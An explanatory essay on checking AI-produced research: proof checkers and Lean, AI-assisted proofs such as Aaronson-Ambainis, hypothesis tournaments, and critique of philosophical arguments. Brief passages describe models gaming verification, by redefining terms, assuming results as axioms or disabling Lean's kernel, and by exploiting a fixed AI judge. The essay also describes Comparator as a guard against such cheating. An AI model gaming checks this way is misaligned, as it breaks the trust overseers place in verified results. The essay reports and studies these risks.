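Several of these proofs failed because they relied on an outside result that was false or did not apply. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a checker designed to expose such results. It splits a proof into small steps and makes a model write out each one in detail. The model must list what each step takes from earlier in the proof, what it takes from the literature and what is routine background. Each result from the literature needs an exact statement, a proof or precise source, and a reason it applies.

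The checker accepts a proof only if it can verify every step. To call a step flawed, it must name a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it then rechecks the objection in case it is a quibble. If five attempts in a row make no progress on the unresolved steps, it rejects the proof.

Sun tested the method on 21 solutions from First Proof's first batch, 11 valid and 10 flawed, with GPT-5.4 as the model. The comparison checkers read the whole proof at once or went through it sentence by sentence. A checker got credit for a flawed proof only if it also located a flawed step. The figures are averages over three trials.

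| Checker | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs caught, of 10 | Total correct, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 in the Codex agent, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 in the Codex agent, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's checker | 8 | 10 | 18 |

All three simpler checkers repeatedly passed Aletheia A's proof for Problem 7. A Gemini model had written that proof and Gemini had approved it, so switching to another company's model did not remove the blind spot. Sun suggests that the doubling rule was hard for GPT-5.4 to refute because counterexamples are scarce online and the model had not learned any.

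Sun's checker rejected all ten flawed proofs, but ten is a small sample. A checker that missed a quarter of flawed proofs would still reject all ten about 6% of the time. In a separate test, Sun shortened the flawed Problem 7 proof and added an assumption that specialists leave unstated, and the checker then accepted it in one run out of ten. Some of the checker's rejections were also based on poor reasons, such as that the doubling claim contradicted an earlier statement. The proof was by contradiction, so it was supposed to reach one.

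The checker's strictness also led it to reject three valid proofs, each of which relied on a convention that specialists take for granted. Researchers working on Problem 7, for example, assume that the groups in question can be written as matrices, and the checker did not add this assumption. Overall it judged 18 proofs correctly, the same number as the sentence-by-sentence checker.

A much simpler method beat both. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of asking whether the proof was correct. Sun suspects that Gemini's training included public discussion of the First Proof solutions, which is plausible because the solutions had been online for months. Sun discarded GPT-5.4 runs whose logs mentioned First Proof, but the logs would not show everything the model had learned in training. It remains unclear from this result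 whether the elaborate procedure is any better than a well-worded prompt.

### Rejecting wrong proofs without losing right ones

Sun's checker would be a poor filter for a search in which correct proofs are rare, because it rejected three of the 11 valid ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, by Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), starts from the concern that wrongly rejecting a correct proof may lose a discovery, whereas accepting a wrong one takes up some of an expert's reading time. The researchers therefore limit the share of correct proofs a checker may reject, for example to 5%, and ask how many wrong proofs it can reject within that limit.

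The usual way to use more computation to check a proof is to ask a model for its verdict many times and reject the proof if enough verdicts are negative. As the number of verdicts per proof increased to 64, the share of wrong proofs rejected rose at first and then levelled off, as one would expect if the model consistently missed some errors.

Their system, OSVerify, separates finding an error from confirming it. It divides a solution into halves and then quarters, and asks a model for possible errors in the whole and in each part. Some of these may be false alarms, so a second stage judges each one separately, 16 times, as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" judgements that any one error receives, and OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold.

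With the small open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and the 5% limit, voting rejected 35.9% of wrong solutions to First Proof problems and OSVerify rejected 58.0%. Training OSVerify's second stage on other mathematics problems raised its rate to 62.3%. On problems from the Putnam, a university competition, voting rejected 38.4% of wrong solutions, while OSVerify rejected 70.4% before training and 89.6% after, so most of the benefit of training did not carry over to research mathematics.

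How much reading this saves experts again depends on the base rate. If 10% of proofs were correct, an expert would read about seven accepted research proofs to find each correct one after voting, and about five after OSVerify. That is a worthwhile saving, but four of those five would still be wrong. The rates are a best case because Nie, Ye and colleagues set the threshold on the same solutions they used to report the results. They used weak models to imitate problems beyond a checker's ability.

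OSVerify was also used with stronger models on current research. Paired with a system that writes proofs, it helped prove three open statements in the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields, and experts confirmed the proofs. It also reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in its area, and found a genuine mistake in every one. The main result of each paper still held after correction. A checker that rejected every proof containing an error would have rejected all 11 of these results, so the second stage has to determine whether an error is fatal.

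OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by Claude and GPT models had missed the mistake. The corrected paper proves the conjecture.

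## Results settled by a proof checker or an experiment

The models that reviewed the draft on the Manin constant missed its mistake 12 times. A proof checker tests every step, including the ones that look too obvious to question, so it does not rely on a reviewer noticing the mistake.

### How Lean checks a proof

To prove a theorem in Lean, the user first writes the statement in Lean's formal language and then gives commands called tactics, such as "rewrite this side using that equation" or "split this into two cases". Tactics are programs and may contain bugs. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research* that these bugs do little harm because tactics only produce a complete record of the derivation, which a small program called the kernel checks against the rules of Lean's logic. A buggy tactic can waste time, but the kernel will still reject a bad derivation.

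A person might write that the sum of two even numbers *a* and *b* is clearly even. A Lean proof has to take numbers *k* and *m* with *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, and derive *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*) from the laws of arithmetic. An appeal to "standard arguments", like those First Proof's referees repeatedly found, gives the kernel nothing to check, so the proof fails.

In the odds rule, the kernel brings P(survive if false) close to zero. A system can submit a million faulty proofs to a sound kernel and have none accepted, whereas a critic that passes 5% of false answers will usually pass at least one in a pool of 50. Critique between models can help the system find a proof sooner, but it doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts that proof.

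### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In November 2026 a startup announced that its AI system had proved a conjecture about quantum computers that Scott Aaronson had raised in a 2008 lecture and later published with Andris Ambainis. The conjecture concerns how many times an algorithm has to read, or query, its input. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, pictures the input as a line of boxes, each containing one bit (a zero or a one). A classical query reveals a single bit, while a quantum query can act on many boxes together, which helps if the contents have a hidden pattern. The question was whether quantum algorithms can also need exponentially fewer queries when the contents are random and the answer is yes or no.

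Earlier work had turned this into a question about polynomials. If a quantum algorithm makes *T* queries, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input bits. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. In a majority vote among about a million random bits, flipping any one bit changes the outcome on fewer than one input in a thousand, so every influence is tiny even though the outcome varies a great deal. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial has low degree and varies a great deal, at least one bit must have a large influence.

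Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, shows that a polynomial of degree at most *d*, with values between 0 and 1 and variance at least *ε*, has a bit whose influence is at least:

(*ε*/*d*)⁷

A classical program can therefore read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant. The bound on the number of reads grows as the eighth power of *T*, the number of quantum queries, rather than exponentially. Doubling *T* multiplies the bound by 256.

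An earlier attempt to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows that a wrong proof can look plausible to an expert who has not checked it carefully. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced the proof in 2019. Aaronson (2019), in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, had not yet studied it carefully, but found that it looked clear, covered the earlier results that a proof would have to cover, and used the concepts he had expected. Keller and Klein later withdrew it.

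The 2026 proof came from the startup Physical Superintelligence, where David Turturean built a harness around an unreleased Anthropic model. Some instances of the model searched for existing ideas, while others proposed new ones, combined and tested them, or supervised the work. Early in the run, the system proposed an inequality that became central to the argument, but it proved two other results before it could prove that one. On the third day it wrote a complete proof with an exponent of 22, which Lean accepted. When asked to improve the result, the system lowered the exponent to 11 and then to 7, and Lean accepted both improvements. The published timeline does not count the failed attempts, so it is hard to say how much the instances' criticism of each other contributed. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he does not know how to divide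 the credit between the harness and the model.

The certificate settles the theorem about polynomials, including a version in Aaronson and Ambainis's terms. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent implementations of Lean repeated the check. According to the startup's notes, the only task left for a human reader is to confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture. This should be fairly easy, because the statement uses little beyond polynomials, averages and strings of bits. The step from polynomials to quantum algorithms relies on theorems that Aaronson and Ambainis had already published.

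One researcher audited the proof and another commented on the formalisation. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, reorganised the argument into four main steps, with help from Anthropic's public models, and accepted weaker exponents to make the ideas easier to see. Their version shows that the proof uses the polynomial's low degree only once, to establish that each input has a small "fractional certificate", a set of weights on the bits that limits how much the polynomial can change when some of them flip. The rest of the argument works for any bounded function with small certificates, whatever its degree. A reader could not easily learn this from the kernel's result. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) reached the conjecture by a different method, also in November.

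Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote about it, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone over it. The certificate is stronger evidence that the theorem is true, since experts can overlook a flaw. The experts were better placed to explain what the theorem means. An explanation was needed because one computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. As Aaronson pointed out, the theorem covers only yes-or-no questions about random inputs and doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring, which exploits a repeating pattern. The theorem also limits how often a computer reads its data, not its total computing time in general.

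### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

If someone translates a conjecture into Lean incorrectly, the kernel may accept a valid proof of a different statement. Similarly, Aletheia gave correct answers to problems other than the ones intended.

Such errors are common even when experts write the statements by hand. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months formalising the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). They carefully checked every statement for missing assumptions and wrong edge cases. Then they had Claude Fable 5 audit each one, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 again.

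| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the formal statement | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |

So 22% of the statements still contained a mistake after expert review. The missing assumptions in the papers were mostly trivial, but each made the theorem false as printed. One theorem, for instance, bounds a positive quantity above by a multiple of a logarithm, which is impossible in the smallest case because the logarithm is zero. Larger collections contain similar errors. Formal Conjectures, a public library of open problems in Lean, had 3,604 statements by October 2026 and had merged 511 fixes for misformalisation, about one for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one fix.

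These audits are among the clearest cases of useful critique. The task suited critique because the auditor could compare two texts and often back an objection with a test. The prompt encouraged the models to try special cases and to look for an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof, either of which would suggest that the formal statement was wrong. People reviewed the objections before changing anything. A lack of objections is weaker evidence. Nobody has found another error in the 50 statements since their release, but an ambiguity that misled the human reviewers and both models would still be there.

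By October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 statements, which shows that those 40 are true. A true statement can still be too weak, for instance because an extra assumption makes it easy to prove.

Ambiguity in the original question causes a different problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses an earlier project that ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. In one of the others, the answer depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading remains open. Lean's checks were correct each time, but they could not show which reading Erdős intended.

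### Which open problems a proof checker can decide

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems on his website as the ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Earlier tests on open problems mostly asked for an object that a program could check, such as a graph with a certain property. This excluded most open problems, which ask for a proof of a general statement. A test in Lean can include them if someone can write the statement using the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

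That condition still excludes much of mathematics. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean. They formalised 36 of the 40 easiest and none of the 74 in the two hardest groups. In areas such as symplectic geometry, Mathlib lacks so many basic definitions that it is often practically impossible to state a recent theorem. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to formalise it because the argument uses standard results that Mathlib doesn't contain, so a failure on this benchmark is weak evidence that the model had no proof.

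Acceptance is much stronger evidence if the model cannot cheat. A model could try to redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, assume the result as an axiom, or switch off the kernel's check. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator, which compiles each submission in isolation, compares its statement and definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. They still have to trust the kernel, Comparator, the isolation software and the formal statements. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that the project had formalised by machine, and the other 50 came from Formal Conjectures.

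With one attempt and $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000. One of the five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It asks how large the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers must be if all the set's subsets have different sums. The first n powers of two have this property, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number could be smaller than theirs by at most a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra's counterexample shows that it can be smaller by any factor, for some n.

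Aletheia's verifier accepted answers to 212 Erdős problems, and people had to read them to find 13 useful ones. In the main run here, the other 66 attempts ended without a verified proof, so nobody had to read them. In Arcadia Alignment's trees, searching harder for an answer that the judge rated highly could lower accuracy, but here extra attempts produced three more solutions and could not make the accepted proofs less reliable. The extra attempts could still waste money, as 172 completed attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures did.

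The kernel's check does not show whether a proof contains a new idea. Bloom has written informal explanations of the five solutions, but he and Adamczewski describe these explanations as placeholders until experts have properly understood the proofs.

### Hypotheses ranked in a tournament

In laboratory science, experiments serve the same purpose as a proof checker, but they take longer and their results are less certain. A system that produces many hypotheses therefore has to choose which to test. Google's AI co-scientist makes this choice largely through critique (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Towards an AI co-scientist*).

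A scientist gives a research goal to a system of agents that all run on Gemini 2.0. Some agents generate hypotheses from the literature, and others review them for novelty and correctness. A ranking agent then runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs. It uses simulated multi-turn debates for the leading hypotheses and a single comparison for lower-ranked ones. Other agents combine and refine the leaders, and the new versions are added to the tournament.

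The tournament produces an Elo rating, a number that chess organisations use to rank players. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200. If hypothesis A has rating *R*ₐ and its rival has rating *R*ᵦ, the predicted chance that A wins is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

After each match, the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more if the win was unexpected. Because one side gains what the other loses, the average stays at 1,200.

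Suppose a pool contains 50 hypotheses, all false. One is better written than the rest and beats an average rival 90% of the time. Its rating will settle about 382 points above the average (400 × log₁₀(0.9/0.1)), at roughly 1,580. If all 50 were true and one won equally often, its rating would also settle around 1,580. The rating depends on how often a hypothesis beats its rivals, not on how many of them are true. This is a numerical example of Mayo's objection to believing whichever claim has best survived criticism.

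Ratings can still be useful for choosing among candidates if the better-supported hypothesis tends to win. Gottweis and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Answers with higher ratings were correct more often, and the top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time. But each of those questions has a correct answer that a good model often finds. For an open research goal, all the candidates may be false, and a high rating would not reveal this.

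The best ratings also rose as the system ran longer. Some of that rise may reflect better hypotheses, but ratings would also rise if refinement only made hypotheses more persuasive to the ranking agent. Similarly, Prasad and Nguyen's debaters grew more confident without becoming more likely to win. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the rating is an automatic evaluation with no independent ground truth.

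### What the laboratory tests found

Laboratories tested a few of the system's hypotheses. The system suggested existing drugs that might be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and specialists helped narrow the list before any experiment. Several of the drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in culture. They included binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma, and KIRA6, a less obvious candidate. Many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients, so these results justify only further tests.

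For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, the system proposed three kinds of protein as drug targets. Guan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested drugs against all three in small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue. Drugs against two of the three reduced fibrosis, so the experiment rejected one proposal that the tournament had not. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. If so, the hypotheses were likely to be true before any agent reviewed them, and their success is weaker evidence that the tournament can identify true hypotheses.

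In the best-known case, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had found that certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species by picking up tails from different viruses that infect bacteria. Before publishing this, they asked the co-scientist how the DNA spreads. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched their result, so their existing experiments could settle the matter at once. However, *New Scientist* reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same group, which described how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés said that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces. The system combined these findings and ranked the result first, which is useful but less of an achievement than finding the mechanism from nothing.

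People chose these three cases and which hypotheses to test in each, so the successes cannot be used to estimate a likelihood ratio for the tournament. To estimate one, a laboratory would have to test a random sample of high-rated and low-rated hypotheses for the same goal, without knowing which were which. If the low-rated hypotheses succeeded as often as the high-rated ones, the ranking would have added nothing beyond the model's general knowledge of the literature.

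Unlike a proof checker with a sound kernel, an experiment has an error rate. If an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a laboratory that tests five such drugs has a 23% chance of seeing at least one pass. Repeating the experiment on fresh samples reduces that risk because it adds new data, which another debate about the first result would not do.

A system depends more on its critics when it can check fewer answers. A proof checker takes little compute to run, so a system can submit every proof it finishes, and poor critique mainly makes the search longer. But a laboratory can test only a handful of hypotheses. If the tournament ranks a true one fortieth, it will probably go untested, so no experiment will reveal the mistake.

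## Philosophical questions with no outside check

A laboratory experiment can show that a highly ranked hypothesis is false, but there is no agreed experiment that would show whether consciousness is a physical process. A proof checker could confirm only that an answer follows from its premises. Philosophers make progress on such questions by criticizing each other's arguments, and developers have built systems in which AI models do the same.

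### An encyclopedia that reviews itself

Southgate (2026), in *The Unfinishable Map*, describes a collection of philosophical articles that AI agents write, criticise and rewrite, with about four hours of human work a week. Southgate fixed five commitments at the start, and no article may contradict them:

- Consciousness is not reducible to physical processes.
- Any influence it has on the physical world works by biasing quantum events.
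- It does have such an influence.
- The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is false.
- Simplicity is an unreliable guide to truth when knowledge is incomplete.

The agents repeat a cycle of 24 tasks. Sixteen come from a queue, mostly for writing and refining articles, and four are detailed reviews in which an agent rewrites an article. In one other review, an agent looks for logical gaps and missing counterarguments, and in another, for strengths worth developing. Agents also compare the articles with each other and with the five commitments. In about two months, the system produced 505 articles and over 1,300 reviews for roughly $540. Claude models wrote the articles and did all but five of the reviews.

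The reviews caught real errors, including references to papers that don't exist. One article dismissed higher-order theories of consciousness on the grounds that a thermometer represents temperature without feeling heat. A review pointed out that these theories are about a mind representing its own states, which a thermometer doesn't do, and an agent rewrote the passage. Among articles with at least three reviews, the average number of critical errors found fell from 1.60 in the first review to 0.54 in the second and 0.29 in the third.

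Some of that fall reflects errors that Claude could not see. When GPT-5.2 Pro compared one article with the philosophy paper it described, it found five significant errors that Claude's reviews had missed. This check was possible because anyone can open the paper. The five commitments have no such source, and Southgate writes that the reviews "cannot verify philosophical truth". The reviews are not allowed to reject a commitment, so surviving them is not evidence that it is true.

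Southgate also worries that the system could become "more confidently wrong" because of how it handles good objections. When one agent raises a counterargument, another rewrites the article to neutralise it, which makes the article more persuasive whether or not its thesis is true. Nothing in the software depends on dualism, so someone could start a second copy with the opposite commitments. If that copy also corrected its references, removed its contradictions and answered its critics, readers would have two polished encyclopedias that disagree about consciousness. Southgate has proposed experiments with other commitments but has not yet run them.

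### Scoring positions by automated debate

A system could instead leave every commitment open to attack and favour whichever position does best. In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues built ArgRank to score positions this way. A language model estimates how strongly each statement in a debate supports or contradicts every other one. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, then gives a statement a high score if other high-scoring statements support it. Each side's score is the average over its statements. No premise is privileged, so a position's score depends on how its statements relate to everything else in the debate.

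ArgRank was poor even at identifying who had argued better. Three people judged 35 debates that ChatGPT had written, and ArgRank matched their majority verdict 54% of the time, close to chance. A formal method matched the verdict 80% of the time, but a person had to encode the arguments and decide which considerations outweighed others, so some of the method's success may have come from that person's judgement.

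One problem was that the models estimating support followed common sense instead of logic. Suppose a dog does not bark if it detects an intruder, and the dog is barking. It follows that the dog has not detected an intruder, but this sounds odd because guard dogs usually do the opposite. On a set of examples that included many odd ones like this, the models separated valid from invalid inferences no better than chance. They were tiny by current standards, so newer models would probably do much better. Valid arguments in philosophy often lead to strange conclusions, so a scorer with this weakness would favour familiar positions.

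Bricman and colleagues also consider a perfect version, which would search for a position that no coherent challenge can defeat. They acknowledge that such a position is guaranteed to be true only if every false position has a coherent challenge that defeats it. With a few further assumptions, they show that this condition amounts to the principle of sufficient reason, the claim that every truth has a reason. They find no good grounds for doubting the principle but can't prove it without arguing in a circle. The search might also never end.

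### Defended positions that contradict each other

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory that precisely defines what it means to defend a position. The theory depends only on which arguments attack which, not on their content. A set of arguments is admissible if no argument in the set attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members.

Take two arguments about consciousness:

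- A: Consciousness is physical, because conscious decisions move our bodies and only physical things can do that.
- B: Consciousness is not physical, because someone could know every physical fact about colour vision without knowing what red looks like.

Arguments A and B have contradictory conclusions, so each attacks the other. A is admissible on its own because it attacks its only attacker, and so is B, but the two together are not admissible because they conflict. Both positions are therefore fully defended, even though their conclusions can't both be true.

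New arguments can change this. Argument C attacks B by holding that a person who sees red for the first time gains an ability but learns no new fact. Argument D attacks C by replying that the person also learns something that can be true or false. The last column of the table applies a cautious rule. It first accepts every argument that has no attackers, then accepts another argument only if the arguments already accepted defeat all its attackers.

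| Arguments considered | Largest defended positions | Accepted by the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A alone; B alone | None |
| A, B, C | A with C | A and C |
| A, B, C, D | A with D; B with D | D |

The physical view of consciousness seems correct after argument C, but argument D leaves the dispute as unsettled as it was at the start. A reader could not have predicted D from the first three arguments.

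A program can work out these results exactly once somebody has written down the arguments and attacks. Writing them down takes judgement, and models are uneven at checking the result. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, gave 112 correct diagrams of short texts to Gemini 3.7 Flash, which flagged problems in 11 of them, sometimes because it misclassified a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. When asked the same question three times, it gave inconsistent verdicts on about 6% of the diagrams. Bąba and Chudziak propose using exact programs for whatever such programs can decide, including whether a text's main claim survives the attacks in its diagram. The diagram could still lack an argument that would defeat the claim.

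Critique can thus show that a position is defensible against the arguments considered. *The Inquiry Complex*, an Oxford project by HAI Lab, similarly aims to help people reach judgements that hold up under a whole set of questions. A model takes a user through the questions that anyone with a serious view on a topic should be able to answer, such as a set drawn from Mill's *On Liberty*. This method doesn't require the topic to have a settled answer.

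The value of such a result depends on who chose the questions or objections. Southgate's system mostly raised standard counterarguments. Noichl (2024), in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, reports that debates between that year's models repeated commonplaces. Noichl instead used GPT-4o to extract 6,059 positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and map which papers argue for or against them. Such a map could help people find published objections that a debate has left out, but it can't include objections that nobody has thought of yet.

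### Debate without a last round

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes philosophy as an endless debate in which people propose ideas, objections and replies. In mathematics, a proof can settle a dispute, perhaps after a few more rounds to find and fix flaws. In debate theory, extra rounds let a judge settle harder questions, but Dai suggests that no fixed number may be enough for every philosophical problem.

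Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical kind of computer that can change its answer any number of times. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is correct. Suppose it prints "physical" after an hour, changes this to "not physical" the next day, and then changes nothing for a year. The answer could already be right, but a year without changes doesn't show that it is right, or even final. Similarly, critics may stop finding objections because none exist or because they have not found the next one.

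If so, repeating the critique until the models raise no more objections won't establish that the answer is true, and any confidence in the answer has to come from the quality of the method that produced it. Two recent proposals aim to provide such a method.

### The case that AI could discover philosophical truths

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) estimates a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog first argues that people already know things they can't verify, for example that stars too distant ever to be seen again still exist, and that the universe did not appear five minutes ago complete with false memories. The essay also gives philosophical examples, such as that logical positivism is false, though serious philosophers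 once held it.

Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction rather than for answering philosophical questions correctly, and a general ability to reason came with that. People could train AI systems directly for philosophical skill, so the systems might go further than people have. Philosophy also needs few experiments, which would let fast systems make progress quickly. Advanced AI could also help design better methods than anyone can think of now.

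One such method is a ladder of graders, which relies on the idea that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Many readers can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote excellent philosophy, though few could write it. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, without rewarding agreement, and developers would use the grades to train systems somewhat better than the graders. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. Developers could repeat the process several times with different models and see where the results agree. If the models were all approaching the truth, their answers should converge, so people could put more trust in the answers they shared.

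The second method comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it. Developers would train many highly capable AIs to reason in different ways. Some would give more weight to intuitions, some would prefer simple theories to ones that fit the data more closely, and some would trust judgements about particular cases over general principles. All would then answer questions that people can check, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. Developers would pick the ways of reasoning with the best record and trust the answers that AIs reach with them on questions nobody can check, perhaps combining several of these ways to even out their quirks.

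Testing a reasoner on questions whose answers can be checked would give philosophy an indirect outside check, though only of the reasoner and not of the philosophical answer itself. Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor's opinion on an unusual case because of the doctor's record on ordinary ones.

### How well models rate philosophical arguments

Repeated critique needs graders who can tell good arguments from bad, and researchers have measured this ability. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an argument. Utilitarians and their opponents, for example, may both accept that a certain objection is relevant, or that it fails to address the view it criticizes. For the dataset, experts rated 951 critiques of short texts on philosophy, politics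 and AI safety, judging among other things how central each critique was and how much of it was correct.

One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is mistaken because the premise is only about what someone believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated that critique between 0.95 and 1.

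Models did better on average than this example suggests. Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model put two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the experts had rated very differently. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model they tested, had an error of 0.080. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports an error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8, but on a smaller selection, so the two models' figures are not strictly comparable.

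A more worrying error is that weak graders overrate bad critiques written by models. In the same follow-up, Qwen3.6-27B gave a rating of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless, compared with 10% of equally bad human-written ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because other AI judges had helped select the model-written critiques, partly for being hard to judge. After training on expert ratings, the model no longer gave such high scores to nearly worthless critiques it had not seen before, and its overall improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques. They still expect a model trained to get high ratings from such a judge to find ways to exploit it, as happened in the debate training with a fixed judge.

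All these scores measure agreement with human experts. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a larger version of the benchmark with 2,140 expert ratings. Its designers estimate that the best possible correlation with these ratings is about 0.85, because the experts disagree with each other. A model that understood an argument better than the experts would lose marks wherever it correctly disagreed with them. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model judges arguments as well as the experts do, but it can't confirm that a later generation judges them better than the experts.

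### Whether the ladder and the track record would work

Agreement between models is good evidence only if they reach it independently. Responding to the objection that an AI without feelings might fail to see why pain is bad, Bentham's Bulldog says that models learn human intuitions from human text. If so, several models could agree that pain is bad merely because they learned from the same authors. The ladder adds another common source, since each generation of models learns from grades given by the previous one.

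A reader of Dai's essay proposed a similar test, which was to build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and trust them if they keep agreeing as they improve. Dai replied that the models could all fail on whole classes of problem that nobody had thought to test. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the models had started with very different views. If one model started from dualism and another from physicalism, both could change positions, and each had learned from different texts and graders, their eventual agreement would be hard to attribute to a common starting point. Training models this differently would be expensive, and nearly all the available philosophy was written by humans.

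Mistakes can also build up over successive generations of models. If each generation has a 5% chance of picking up a mistake that none of its successors can detect, the chance that ten generations all avoid one is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). In *Project ideas*, Finnveden (2024) doubts that someone who had gone down a bad path of moral deliberation would still share the standards by which people now would call it bad. The last generation might therefore sincerely report that everything had gone well even if it had not.

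Shulman's proposal depends on whether skill at checkable questions carries over to philosophical ones. The philosopher Timothy Williamson's view of philosophy gives some reason to think it does. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), he regards philosophy as a science that, like mathematics, does no experiments. If he is right, reasoning habits that succeed elsewhere should mostly succeed in philosophy too.

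The evidence for transfer is mixed. In Cooper and colleagues' test, generally more capable models tended to rate arguments better, which fits the idea of transfer. But extended reasoning, which developers train mainly on mathematics and code, reduced the error in only six of ten comparisons and raised it in three, mostly by small amounts. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that this training does not generalise to philosophical questions. A newer result is more encouraging: Opus 4.8's error fell from 0.065 to 0.050 when it reasoned before rating. Neither test examined whether the models' philosophical conclusions are true.

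Even complete transfer of skill could leave the choice of method open. Suppose two AIs handle data the same way and have identical records in chemistry and forecasting. In ethics, one trusts its intuitions about particular cases and the other trusts only general principles. Their records can't show which to believe, because this difference never affects a checkable answer. A commenter on Forethought's website predicted that a far superior AI will tell people there are no objective moral truths, and that philosophers like the essay's author will refuse to accept it. If that happened, the philosophers might be stubborn, or the AI's method might have failed outside the area where people had tested it.

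Wrong starting points are the hardest problem for repeated critique. Suppose someone believes that equal suffering matters equally whoever feels it, that animals can suffer as much as people, and that animal suffering does not matter. A critic can prove that these beliefs can't all be true. This is progress, and it needs no experiment, but the proof does not show which belief to give up. Someone who is surest that equal suffering matters equally will start caring about animals, while someone who is surest that animal suffering does not matter will decide that suffering counts only in people. Both end up consistent, so more criticism of their consistency will not resolve their disagreement.

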